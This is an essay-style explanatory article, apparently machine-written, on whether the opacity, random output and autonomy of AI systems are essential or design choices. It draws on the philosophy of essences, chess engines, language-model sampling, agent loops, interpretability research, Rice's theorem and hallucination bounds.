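# Which properties of current AI systems are essential and which are design choices: opacity, random output and autonomy

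## What it means to call a property of AI essential

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people associate with thinking, such as playing chess, screening loan applications, translating or writing programs. Critics and enthusiasts both tend to describe an AI as a black box that gives unpredictable answers and acts on its own. More exact names for these three properties are opacity, random output and autonomy. A system is opaque to a person who cannot learn, in useful time, why it produced an output, so the same system can be opaque to a bank's customer and clear to the engineer who built it. Output is random when it depends partly on a chance draw, so the same request can bring different answers. A system is autonomous to the extent that developers or users have set it up to act without a person's involvement.

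Many people go further and say that AI has these properties by nature. Whether they are right affects what regulation would do. A law requiring AI systems to account for their outputs would amount to a ban if no system could ever do so, but would only add to the cost of AI if such accounts were possible but expensive.

In the sense used here, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* defines an essential property of an object as one that it must have, and an accidental property as one that it has but could lack. Outside philosophy, accidental properties are more often called "contingent". Socrates is the standard example. According to Roca-Royes's *Essential Properties and Individual Essences*, people commonly think that being human is essential to him, while being a philosopher plausibly is not.

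It is easy to confuse a property that a thing could have lacked with one that it could lose. Once Socrates had served as an Athenian soldier, he could never stop being someone who had served, but he might have stayed at home instead. Trained neural networks may be similar. Perhaps nobody can make a finished network readable, even though its developers could have trained a readable one instead.

The word "possible" also has several meanings. It is physically impossible for the Eiffel Tower to travel faster than light, but not logically impossible. In everyday speech, "it's possible" often means only "I don't know that it's false". "Nobody knows how to build a readable language model" describes current knowledge, and one good result would make it out of date. It is fairly weak evidence for the much stronger claim that nobody could build one.

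### The class of systems

Claims about AI are mostly claims about kinds of thing, and a property that is necessary for membership in a kind may not be necessary for the individual members. Every bachelor is necessarily unmarried, but Michael, who is a bachelor, could marry and stop being one. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a related problem with the example of a man who is both a mathematician and a cyclist. Described as a mathematician, he seems to be essentially rational and only accidentally two-legged, and described as a cyclist, the other way round. Quine concluded that it makes no sense to ask what is essential to the man himself, apart from any description. Defenders of essences disagree. They argue that the number two could not have failed to be greater than one, even if someone refers to it as "the number of Martian moons".

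The question about AI doesn't require settling that dispute, because it is always asked about systems that fit some description. Here, an essential property is one that no member of a stated class of systems can lack, and a contingent property is one that members of the class have but could lack. A claim that a property is essential has no definite meaning unless the class is stated. "AI is opaque" might be about all AI, machine learning (systems that derive their behaviour from data), deep neural networks (machine learning with many layers of simple numerical units), transformer language models (the kind of network behind today's chatbots), or one company's product.

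Even "chess engines" is too wide a class for a single answer about opacity. The basic method of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, is minimax search, as its FAQ explains. The program tries its own moves and then the opponent's replies, scores each resulting position, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the best reply. For years people wrote the scoring formula by hand, and a score of 1 meant an advantage of about one pawn. A neural network took over most of the scoring in version 12, in 2020, and Stockfish 16.1 dropped the handwritten formula altogether. A score of 1 now means a 50% chance of winning. The older engines were not perfectly clear either. A person can check any one step of a search, but there are too many steps to check them all. The developers of Stockfish 18 report over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware.

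A small decision tree is a machine learning system with little or no opacity, random output or autonomy. It is a flow chart of questions that an algorithm has learned from data, such as whether a loan applicant's income is above a certain figure or whether she has missed a payment in the past year. A loan officer can follow the path from the application to the verdict. The same application always leads to the same verdict, and the tree does nothing until somebody submits an application. A tree with ten thousand branches would be harder to follow.

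An ordinary chatbot contains billions of learned numbers that no user can read, and it usually words its answer differently when asked the same question again. If it can only write text in a window, it does not act on its own in any way that would worry an employer. But the same model can act on its own in that way if it has a web browser and a company credit card.

Language models are a subset of machine learning systems, which are a subset of AI systems. If all machine learning must have a property, then so must all language models. A counterexample to a claim about one class also refutes the same claim about any larger class that contains it. For example, a readable decision tree refutes the claim that all machine learning must be opaque, and therefore the claim that all AI must be, but it does not affect the claim about language models.

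The definition of AI is open to dispute. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding reading of the European Union's AI Act, exclude a minimax chess program that uses rules of thumb to judge positions. Yet they count expert systems and search methods among the techniques of AI. Defining AI to exclude programs with handwritten rules also removes many of the readable examples, without adding to our knowledge of the systems that remain.

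### Four meanings of "inherent"

Sometimes a property is inherent because the definition contains it. The European Commission treats some degree of autonomy as necessary for a system to count as AI, and the ability to keep learning after release as optional. By this definition all AI is autonomous, but the condition is weak. A program that waits for a person to type something in and then works out a recommendation by itself meets it, and the Commission's own examples of AI include an e-mail spam filter. No machine can refute such a claim, since its defender can always reply that the machine is not AI. A critic can instead show that other people use the terms differently, or that a term has changed its meaning partway through the argument, as when someone starts from the autonomy of a spam filter and ends with a warning about software that pursues its own plans.

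A property may also be provably unavoidable, if there is a mathematical proof that any system satisfying certain assumptions must have it. A critic then has to find a mistake in the proof or show that the systems people care about do not satisfy the assumptions. In practice, the second approach is more promising.

Much more often, people who say "inherent" mean that avoiding the property would reduce accuracy or speed, or take more money or effort. Chess programmers have disagreed about whether varying results are inherent in parallel search. In *arm 1 cpu 1 thread and stockfish nondeterministic*, the forum user stavros played the same seven opening moves many times on an old single-processor phone. With the engine set to one thread (one stream of computation), the replies and scores were identical every time. With two threads, the scores differed, and sometimes the moves did too. In another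 discussion, *Crafty 25.6 search stability*, one participant said that any parallel chess program would show this variation. Another saw no reason why results should differ if the programmer makes the threads wait for each other properly.

Some parallel searches repeat exactly. In one, only the timings changed from run to run. But in its first version every helper thread searched the same positions, so a second helper was useless and its programmer had to rework it. The Chessprogramming wiki explains why one simple design has this problem. Its processors all search the same tree and share only a table of results, and the gain in speed comes from their searches diverging. The claim that any parallel engine must vary was therefore wrong, but there was some support for the claim that an engine that never varies takes extra work. Refuting a claim about cost requires a system that lacks the property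 and does the same task as well for the same money. The answer can also change as costs fall.

Developers could avoid other properties, perhaps with little effort, but competition selects for them. The Stockfish project accepts or rejects a change to the playing code after tens of thousands of test games against an older version. Under that rule, being readable does not help a formula that loses. When version 12 introduced the neural network, it reportedly won ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11, and the project began to phase out the handwritten formula. Nobody had proved that this was necessary, and the old code still runs. Evidence against the claim that competition selects for a property would be a system that lacks the property and still keeps its users, or a change in the rules of the contest after which developers behave differently. For example, if a chess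 league gave points for readable evaluation, some developers would probably provide it.

These meanings are easy to confuse, usually when a claim involves ability. One working system that people can read refutes "all AI must be opaque". It refutes "all highly capable AI must be opaque" only if the system is itself highly capable, and people have to agree on what counts as highly capable. In 2014 Stockfish 5, with its handwritten formula, beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-highest-rated player in the world, in a match where he had an older engine's help in two games and an extra pawn in the other two. Stockfish was highly capable at chess, but this is little evidence about whether a system that must both draft contracts and debug programs can be readable. However, if someone raises the standard for "highly capable" each time a readable system meets it, no evidence could refute their claim.

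### How a language model produces text

The argument about random output depends on a mechanism simple enough to describe in full. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. For each new token, the computer does the following.

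1. It turns the text so far into tokens and runs them through the network, a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights.
2. The network returns one score, called a logit, for every token on the list. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular.
3. A formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. For a token with logit z_i, the probability is p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T), where the sum runs over the whole list and T is a setting called temperature.
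4. A separate procedure, the decoder, picks one token.
5. The program adds that token to the text and starts again.

Suppose the list had only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. They add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, dividing by T doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0, which makes the top token more probable.

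| Setting | A (logit 2) | B (logit 1) | C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Greedy decoding | always | never | never |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more than 1.)

Sampling means picking the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares it to throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into a piece for each token that is as long as the token's probability. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the longest piece. Most software calls this temperature zero and handles it as a special case, because setting T = 0 in the formula would mean dividing by zero. Small differences at each step compound quickly over a sentence. If ten steps in a row had the probabilities in the table,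 sampling would reproduce the greedy text about 2 times in 100 at temperature 1 and about 24 times in 100 at temperature 0.5.

The weights and the logits are the same in every row of that table. According to *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026), temperature changes how the decoder explores the probabilities, not what the model has learned. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, call it imprecise to describe such a model as inherently stochastic, or random, because the same model can run with a sampling decoder or a greedy one. The model outputs a set of probabilities, which is no more random in itself than a forecast of a 30% chance of rain. Even when the decoder samples, it usually uses pseudo-random numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed, and under controlled conditions the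 same seed reproduces the same text.

Hydari and Iqbal's point is about the model, though, and most people use a service built on one. Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, so developers have a reason to sample. On a busy server, even greedy output can vary for numerical reasons.

The same formula gives a small example of a provable property. An exponential is never zero, so at any temperature above zero every token has some chance of being selected, however the model was trained. The proof assumes that the decoder draws from the full list of tokens, so it does not apply to top-k sampling, which discards all but the k most probable tokens before the draw.

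### From model to agent

A large language model (LLM) on its own returns text and stops. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop, with tools that let it choose and carry out actions. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The goal matters because it gives the loop a stopping point.

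*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The surrounding program, or harness, first assembles a prompt. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user's permission, and finally the user's request. The model then produces text as described above, either a message to the user or a request for a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces an ordinary message and control returns to the user.

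The model can act on a file only by writing a request, which ordinary software carries out, refuses, or stops to ask a person about. A chance difference between two tokens can matter more in such a loop than in conversation. In Hydari and Iqbal's example of a customer-service agent, one token leads to looking up the order and another to passing the case to a human, and everything afterward differs.

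People define "agent" in different ways. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likes to call agents "AI systems that can do work for you independently", as Willison notes with some irritation. Altman's usage makes an agent independent by definition, whereas on Willison's, a program that asks for approval before every command is still an agent, and how much it does unsupervised is a setting. A model that is now part of an agent need not have been part of one, just as Michael need not have been a bachelor.

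### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish what follows from a definition or a set of premises, and can show when a word has changed its meaning, but it cannot measure the trade-offs of removing a property. A proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, including any that nobody has built yet. A working system without the property proves that such a system is possible at that level of ability. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is impossible, since perhaps few people have tried to build it. Measured trade-offs hold for the tasks, budgets and date of the test. What developers ship is good evidence of what they chose given their rivals and customers, but not of what else they could have built. Legal texts record what lawmakers assumed and what they require, and lawmakers can be wrong about engineering. Experiments can show how calling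 a property inherent changes people's judgements, but they do not test whether it is inherent.

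## Philosophical arguments that neural networks are opaque by nature

Before philosophers debated the opacity of neural networks, they debated the opacity of computer simulations, in which a machine performs far more calculations than a scientist could check. That debate produced the definition that Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, describes as the earliest and most often cited. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque (opaque with respect to knowledge) to someone at a given time if they do not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". He calls it essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements.

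A proof that a student has not read yet is opaque to her in the weaker sense, because she may come to understand it by studying it. A simulation that performs a trillion operations is opaque to her in the stronger sense, because she could never work through them all. Humphreys leaves it fairly open which elements count as relevant. For example, one mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to mention.

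Humphreys uses "impossible" to mean impossible for actual people with the time they have. He calls it a philosophical fantasy to say that people could, in principle, work out any simulation without computers. His definition is more demanding than the one used here because it requires knowledge of *all* the relevant elements, whereas a loan applicant might need to know only three of them to learn why a bank refused her.

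### The system or the reader

The definition refers to the nature of the person trying to understand the system, although the word "essentially" suggests a fact about the system itself. During the French Revolution, for example, teams of human computers calculated enormous tables for the new decimal system. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how each of them needed to understand only one step, while a leading mathematician could survey the whole calculation.

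Greif concludes that essential opacity lasts as long as a person has no realistic way around their limits. It is not firmly grounded in the process itself, and it does not hold in every possible world. Humphreys accepts something similar. When critics suggested that mathematicians might one day find exact solutions to equations that now require simulation, he replied that the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would then disappear. So a process can be essentially opaque to every living scientist even when there is a clearer route to the same result that nobody has found.

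Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some cases of opacity are "agent-neutral" or "agent-independent", meaning that they don't depend on the knower, and that the usual accounts fail to explain them. A case of this kind would help an essentialist about neural networks, since no better tool or cleverer reader would remove the opacity. However, it's hard to see how the calculations in a trained network could be one, because a computer could in theory print every one of them, as Søgaard (2024) points out in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. They are opaque because there are too many for anyone to take in.

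The definition also covers a lot of ordinary software. By Humphreys's standard, the older versions of Stockfish, which used a handwritten formula, were essentially opaque to their users because the searches were too long to check. If neural networks are essentially opaque in this sense, so are most large programs, and the reason can't be specific to neural networks.

People are opaque too. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses sleep apnea in Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, he suspects that his eyebrows influenced her. Mary may not know whether they did, since people's reports of their own reasons are often unreliable, and nobody can print out what happened in her brain. Søgaard thinks networks are less opaque than people in practice. This weakens the case for replacing a network with a human expert on grounds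 of opacity alone, though it doesn't make the network any clearer.

### Secrecy, lack of training and mismatch

Much of the opacity people complain about is unrelated to the nature of neural networks. In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies and institutions may conceal how a system works. The people affected may lack the training to read code. Or machine learning, which adjusts a great many numbers at once to improve a score, may not match the way people reason, with a few meaningful concepts at a time.

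Secrecy is a choice, and a court can reverse it by ordering disclosure. People's lack of training is not a choice about any particular product, but nothing in the software requires it either, and an expert witness can make up for it in a single court case. Only the mismatch might be essential, and *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* treats it as a variant of Humphreys's idea.

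In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the law professor Cofone uses a similar division and considers secrecy the most consequential of the three. His main example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Managers set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predictions. According to a lawsuit, about 90% of appealed denials of coverage were reversed, but fewer than 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients may have had the strongest cases, so the error rate among all denials could be lower. The company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal documents.

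Nobody had to look inside the model to learn any of this. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) call the importance of technical opacity "often overblown" for that reason in a longer article, *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*. Developers can disclose error rates, the features a system uses and the nature of its training data even when the model is unreadable. This seems right, but a patient could know all of those things and still not know why the tool gave her two weeks of care instead of four. Cofone concedes that even engineers often cannot say exactly why a complex system gave a particular output. The shorter piece's closing claim that algorithmic opacity "isn't a fact about technology" is therefore too strong, and the "usually" in its title is more accurate.

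Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, goes further and calls the inscrutability of computer systems a category error. In his view, critics look for understanding in the mechanism when they should look at the people who built the system and decided it was fit for a purpose. He describes two ways to understand a system without following its internal steps. An investigator can study its design, including its purpose, the requirements the developers set and the alternatives they rejected. She can also study its inputs, outputs and effects. The news organisation ProPublica used this second method on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely an arrested person is to be arrested again. It found that the tool wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

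Kroll admits that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand. But he says that when developers apply learning methods to data without asking what the result should capture, the inscrutability is a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness". This is a good argument against excusing a developer who says that nobody could have known. However, most essentialists deny that anyone can trace a particular output to its reasons, and Kroll's argument doesn't show that anyone can.

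The argument is also weaker for a general chatbot than for a credit model, because knowing a system's purpose helps most when it has only one. Jonathan, an operations researcher commenting on Schliesser (2026) in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, makes a related point. Developers train an ordinary machine learning model to answer a specific question well by a specific measure. They train a language model to predict text, then tune it against measures outsiders cannot see, and users ask it to solve their own problems.

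Schliesser calls opacity a "design feature" of current language models, which could mean that designers chose it or that it is inherent in the design. He explicitly sets aside whether such opacity comes from physical reality or from a weighing of costs and benefits. He claims that neither users nor engineers can currently survey the steps behind an output in real time, and that they may often be unable to do so afterwards.

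Schliesser compares language models with aircraft, which carry recorders so that investigators can work backwards from a crash to its cause. Language models have no equivalent, and he sometimes wonders whether one is possible at reasonable cost. When a reader commented that, as far as anyone knows, no auditor could ever map how a language model's outputs arise, Schliesser replied that he did not want to rule out future developments. His view is therefore compatible with opacity being contingent.

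### Five properties of deep networks

Knowing which feature of a network causes the mismatch helps determine whether the mismatch is essential. Søgaard examines five features that other writers have blamed and distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters, or weights, resulted from its training data.

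His test is to take a model that everyone considers clear, add one feature, and see whether the model becomes opaque. He uses two clear models, a small decision tree and a small naive Bayes classifier. The classifier estimates from simple frequencies how strongly each piece of evidence, such as a word in an e-mail, points to each answer, and then combines the estimates. The middle two columns below give his verdicts.

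| Feature | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? | Could a network lack it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No | Yes, often with a loss of performance |
| Continuity | Values on a sliding scale instead of a few fixed ones | No | No | Largely, with two-valued parameters |
| Nonlinearity | The output is not just a weighted sum of the inputs | No | No | Yes, but it could then do very little |
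| Instrumentality | Internal quantities to which nobody gave a meaning | No | No | In part |
| Incrementality | Learning from small batches of data in some order | No | Yes, unless every order gives the same result | Yes, at a cost |

*Size.* Suppose a naive Bayes classifier judges film reviews. If a short review has four positive words and two negative ones, a person can see why the classifier calls it positive. As reviews get longer, they soon contain more relevant words than anyone can hold in mind. But each parameter is still a frequency that anyone can recompute from the data, so even a huge classifier of this type is not training-opaque. Networks can be small, but Søgaard notes that high performance often requires large ones.

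Continuous values do not by themselves make a model opaque, although people may find yes-or-no values easier to reason about than decimals. Naive Bayes works with probabilities and is easy to follow, as is a decision tree that asks whether someone is over six feet tall and older than 15. Researchers have also built neural networks whose parameters take only two values, but by Søgaard's reasoning these networks are still not readable because they have too many parameters.

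*Nonlinearity.* The most common nonlinear activation function in neural networks outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. Decision trees are nonlinear too. Søgaard says that many deep networks omit nonlinear activation functions, but a network with only linear layers is equivalent to a single weighted sum. Such a network could not learn to accept red cylinders and blue boxes while rejecting red boxes and blue cylinders, which a decision tree can do with three questions.

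*Instrumentality.* Between its input and its output, a network computes quantities that nobody defined. Søgaard answers that people also combine variables all the time. To compute momentum, for example, they multiply velocity by mass, which is itself volume times density. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have a name and a theory for mass, while nobody has either for 0.37 times a person's age minus 1.2 times their rent. He also gives a better example, clustering methods, which people tend to regard as clear even though the groups they produce need not match any existing category. Developers can remove some instrumentality by adding a concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named concepts through which the prediction must pass, but the other layers stay as they were.

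*Incrementality.* A network usually learns from small batches of examples, and its final parameters can depend on the order of the batches. If nobody records the order, even a network with two parameters is training-opaque. The missing record doesn't affect inference-opacity, because a network that happened to get the same parameters from random initialization would be just as easy or hard to read. Developers can record the order or train on all the data at once, though the second option takes a lot of computation for large datasets and the result can still depend on the random starting values. Some learning methods, such as ID5R, which builds decision trees, give the same result whatever the order of the examples.

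One might object that networks are opaque because they combine all five features. Søgaard replies that not all networks have all five, and that he has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque, whatever its other features. He offers the bold empirical hypothesis that no small models are inference-opaque.

Even a small network can be hard to understand. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that tries to explain networks mathematically, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One of them has 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers in sequence and correctly gives the position of the second-largest 95.3% of the time. A person could work through one sequence by hand in fewer than 3,000 multiplications, but ARC did not fully understand the network despite substantial effort. The largest network that ARC's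 researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters.

ARC's standard is stricter than Søgaard's. It requires deducing a network's accuracy from its parameters, at least as efficiently as one could estimate it by testing random inputs, and ARC's standard for full understanding is higher still. The researchers succeeded with a ten-parameter network, deducing an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. An expert might fail ARC's test on the larger, 432-parameter network and still be able to explain in general why it gives its answers. But ARC's researchers could describe only some of its 16 internal units, so Søgaard's hypothesis looks doubtful unless 432 parameters is too many to count as small.

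The researchers also built a network by hand for the same task. It has 22 internal units instead of 16, gets 99% of the answers right, and works by a method they can state. Although it is larger, it is easier to understand, which suggests that size alone doesn't explain opacity and that it matters a great deal whether somebody arranged the parameters according to a plan.

### What the calculations stand for

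Greif distinguishes opacity of the algorithm, where a person cannot follow the internal operations, from opacity of the model, where a person cannot see how those operations relate to the thing in the world that the model is about. Someone can follow every calculation in a program and still not know what the numbers represent. For example, a clerk with a calculator could check a multiplication inside a credit-scoring network without learning whether the result had anything to do with the applicant's savings.

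According to Greif, the first problem comes mainly from complexity, so researchers may be able to solve it by simplifying the system. The second comes from the universality of computers. The same basic operations can model the weather, a market or a sentence, so they resemble none of these in particular. A single brushstroke in a painting may stand for a branch, but a computer's operations are more like letters of the alphabet, which mean nothing until they form words. To learn what a computer model represents, people have to interpret its output or use other knowledge from outside the model.

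If that were enough to make a system opaque, every computer program would be opaque. Programmers supply the missing knowledge by naming the quantities, such as "gross pay" and "tax" in a payroll program. Deep networks form their own internal categories during training, and Greif adds that their designers deliberately avoid modelling them on real brains, so a reader can't use labels or a resemblance to brains to interpret them. His argument shows that the meaning has to come from outside the calculation, but not whether someone can supply it after training.

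### The argument in numbered premises

The strongest case for essential opacity combines several of these points.

1. Training sets a network's parameters from data, and no person chooses them one by one.
2. A network that can do demanding work has more parameters than anyone could survey in useful time.
3. Because of premise 1, nobody has given a meaning to the network's internal quantities.
4. To learn why a network produced an output, a person must either survey the parameters involved or rely on a shorter account that she can understand and that is true to the calculation.
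5. If nobody gave a meaning to a network's internal quantities, nobody can find such an account.
6. Therefore, nobody can learn in useful time why a network that does demanding work produced its output.

Premise 1 is true of nearly all networks in use, but it proves little on its own. Cynthia Rudin's case for interpretable models, for instance, relies on models that algorithms learn from data but that people can still read. Premise 2 is true of today's language models, though it depends on what counts as demanding. Premise 3 is true of ordinary training, but developers can partly avoid what it describes by using a concept bottleneck.

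The argument depends mostly on premise 5, which is false as a general claim. Nobody gave the heart its function, yet anatomists discovered that it pumps blood. Similarly, nobody specified what any unit in ARC's 432-parameter network should represent, but the researchers worked out that one unit tracks roughly the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They could not do the same for most of the other units. People can therefore sometimes find meanings that nobody put there, and how often they can do so in a large language model is an empirical question.

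An essentialist could claim only that nobody has yet found a full account of any large network, but that describes current knowledge. She could instead strengthen premise 5 to say that any account short enough to read must misdescribe the network. Søgaard gives this some support by comparing explaining a network to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, since a one-page summary leaves out a lot and a shorter one leaves out more. But a summary can omit most of the book and still give the correct reason Frodo went to Mordor. To establish the stronger premise, she would have to show that a short account always leaves out the reason for the output.

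Søgaard reports that small networks can often imitate large ones, and that researchers have removed 95% of parameters with only a small loss of performance. Some of the size is therefore unnecessary. But a million-parameter network pruned this much still has 50,000 parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the network that ARC could not fully explain.

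## Mathematical limits on predicting AI and on avoiding its errors

Several writers argue that it is mathematically impossible to predict what a neural network will do, or even to prove that it will never do some particular thing. Others have proved theorems about false answers, and some conclude that language models will always give a few. Most of the proofs are sound, so the disagreement is mainly about which systems they cover.

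### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten halts, while one that searches for an odd number divisible by two never does. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that nobody can write a checker that takes any program and any input and always determines correctly whether the program will halt.

Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then build it into a new program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and does the following.

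1. It runs the checker to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input.
2. If the checker's answer is yes, Contrary enters an endless loop.
3. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

Now somebody gives Contrary its own text. Contrary runs forever if the checker's answer is that it will finish, and stops if the answer is that it will run forever, so the checker is wrong either way.

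In 1953 H. G. Rice extended this result to nearly every question about what programs do. According to Rice's theorem, no single method can decide for every program whether it has a given property, as long as the property concerns the program's behaviour and some programs have it while others don't. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the simple example of whether a program adds one to any number it is given.

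Suppose a method could tell whether any given program adds one to a number. To find out whether some program P finishes on a certain input, a programmer could write a new program that first runs P on that input, then takes a number and adds one to it. The new program adds one if P finishes, and otherwise it never outputs anything. Using the method to check whether the new program adds one would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such method can exist.

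With small changes, the same proof works for "never outputs a customer's password" or "always does what its developers intended". *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses this proof to argue that nobody can verify that a very general AI system is aligned (behaves as people intend).

### Yampolskiy's argument that AI is unpredictable

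Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals. He lists Rice's theorem as a closely related result but doesn't use it in his proof, which is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as the system. But he defines a superintelligence as smarter than any person, so he concludes that nobody can predict its decisions.

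The proof's weak step is the inference that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. Stockfish plays chess far better than its developers, but they can find out what it will play in a given position, without getting better at chess, by running a second copy on one thread and having it search the same number of positions. If the proof excludes such help, it shows at most that an unaided person cannot predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. That person could still predict many of them, just as a beginner can predict that Stockfish will give checkmate when it has a mate in one.

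Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, and that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could predict that it would try to win, though not its individual moves. He also cites physicists who found that some processes are predictable on a large scale even when their small details are not. Large-scale prediction is enough for many purposes. For example, a hospital that uses software to schedule operations needs to know that the software will never book two patients into one theatre at the same time, but it does not need to predict every timetable.

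The unpredictability he describes is also unrelated to chance, since a system whose output repeats exactly could still surprise everyone the first time.

### From the theorem to actual systems

Rice's theorem covers programs in general, so if it made AI unpredictable by nature, it would do the same to payroll software and web browsers. Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Rahwan and Cebrian, who write that Turing and Alonzo Church showed it to be impossible to ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it. That is true only of a method that has to work for every algorithm. For example, anyone can see, without running it, that a program consisting only of the instruction "print 7" will print 7. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) similarly cautions that the theorem leaves open whether someone can settle a particular case.

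The halting question is easy to answer for a language model. The computer produces each token with a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers. The number of multiplications depends on the size of the network and the length of the text, which are both finite, so the pass always ends. A whole answer takes one pass per token, so it always ends if the developer has set a maximum length.

An agent may run forever. Suppose a user asks one to keep repairing a program until all the tests pass, and one of the tests is impossible to pass. The harness may then keep calling the model indefinitely. If the developer caps the loop at 50 steps, the agent can make at most 50 model calls and run 50 commands. The cap alone doesn't guarantee that the agent stops, because a single command can start a program that never finishes, so the harness also needs a time limit for each command. With limits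 of ten minutes per command and one minute per model call, the agent stops within 550 minutes, whatever its weights are. Nobody has to understand the network to prove this. The disadvantage is that the agent can't finish tasks that need more than 50 steps.

A programmer may be able to prove that a particular uncapped loop ends. Turing's theorem only means that no method can determine, for every such loop, whether it ends.

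*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers build alignment and guaranteed halting into an AI model's architecture instead of checking for them afterwards, because Rice's theorem implies that no method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. This makes sense for halting, which a step limit can guarantee. Alignment is much harder to build in, partly because a proof would need an exact definition of what people want.

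Even questions about what a model will output are decidable in principle if the model has fixed weights, greedy decoding and a maximum length for prompts and answers. Such a model can receive only finitely many prompts, so a computer could try them all to see whether any produces a customer's password. In practice, this would take far too much computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's rules out a cleverer method that proves something about this one model without trying every prompt.

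### Why a good predictor of text states falsehoods

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements in a language model's output. They differ from variation between runs, since a model can give the same wrong date every time.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a minimum rate of hallucination for certain base models, which are models trained only to predict text. Their result concerns arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from any rule, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. It applies only if the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in ordinary text. Training a model to predict text tends to make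 it calibrated.

The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on her list. There is then about a 20% chance that the next bird will be of a species new to her list. Similarly, if a fifth of the training documents about lunches report a lunch that no other document mentions, about a fifth of future documents will report lunches that are not in the training data. A calibrated model has to give roughly that much probability to such lunches. Nothing in the data shows which of them happened, and almost no conceivable lunch did, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

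With a probability of at least 99%, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ (facts that appear exactly once) / n − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. For a million documents, a fifth of them with one-off facts, and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007 of such statements wrong, or about 19%.

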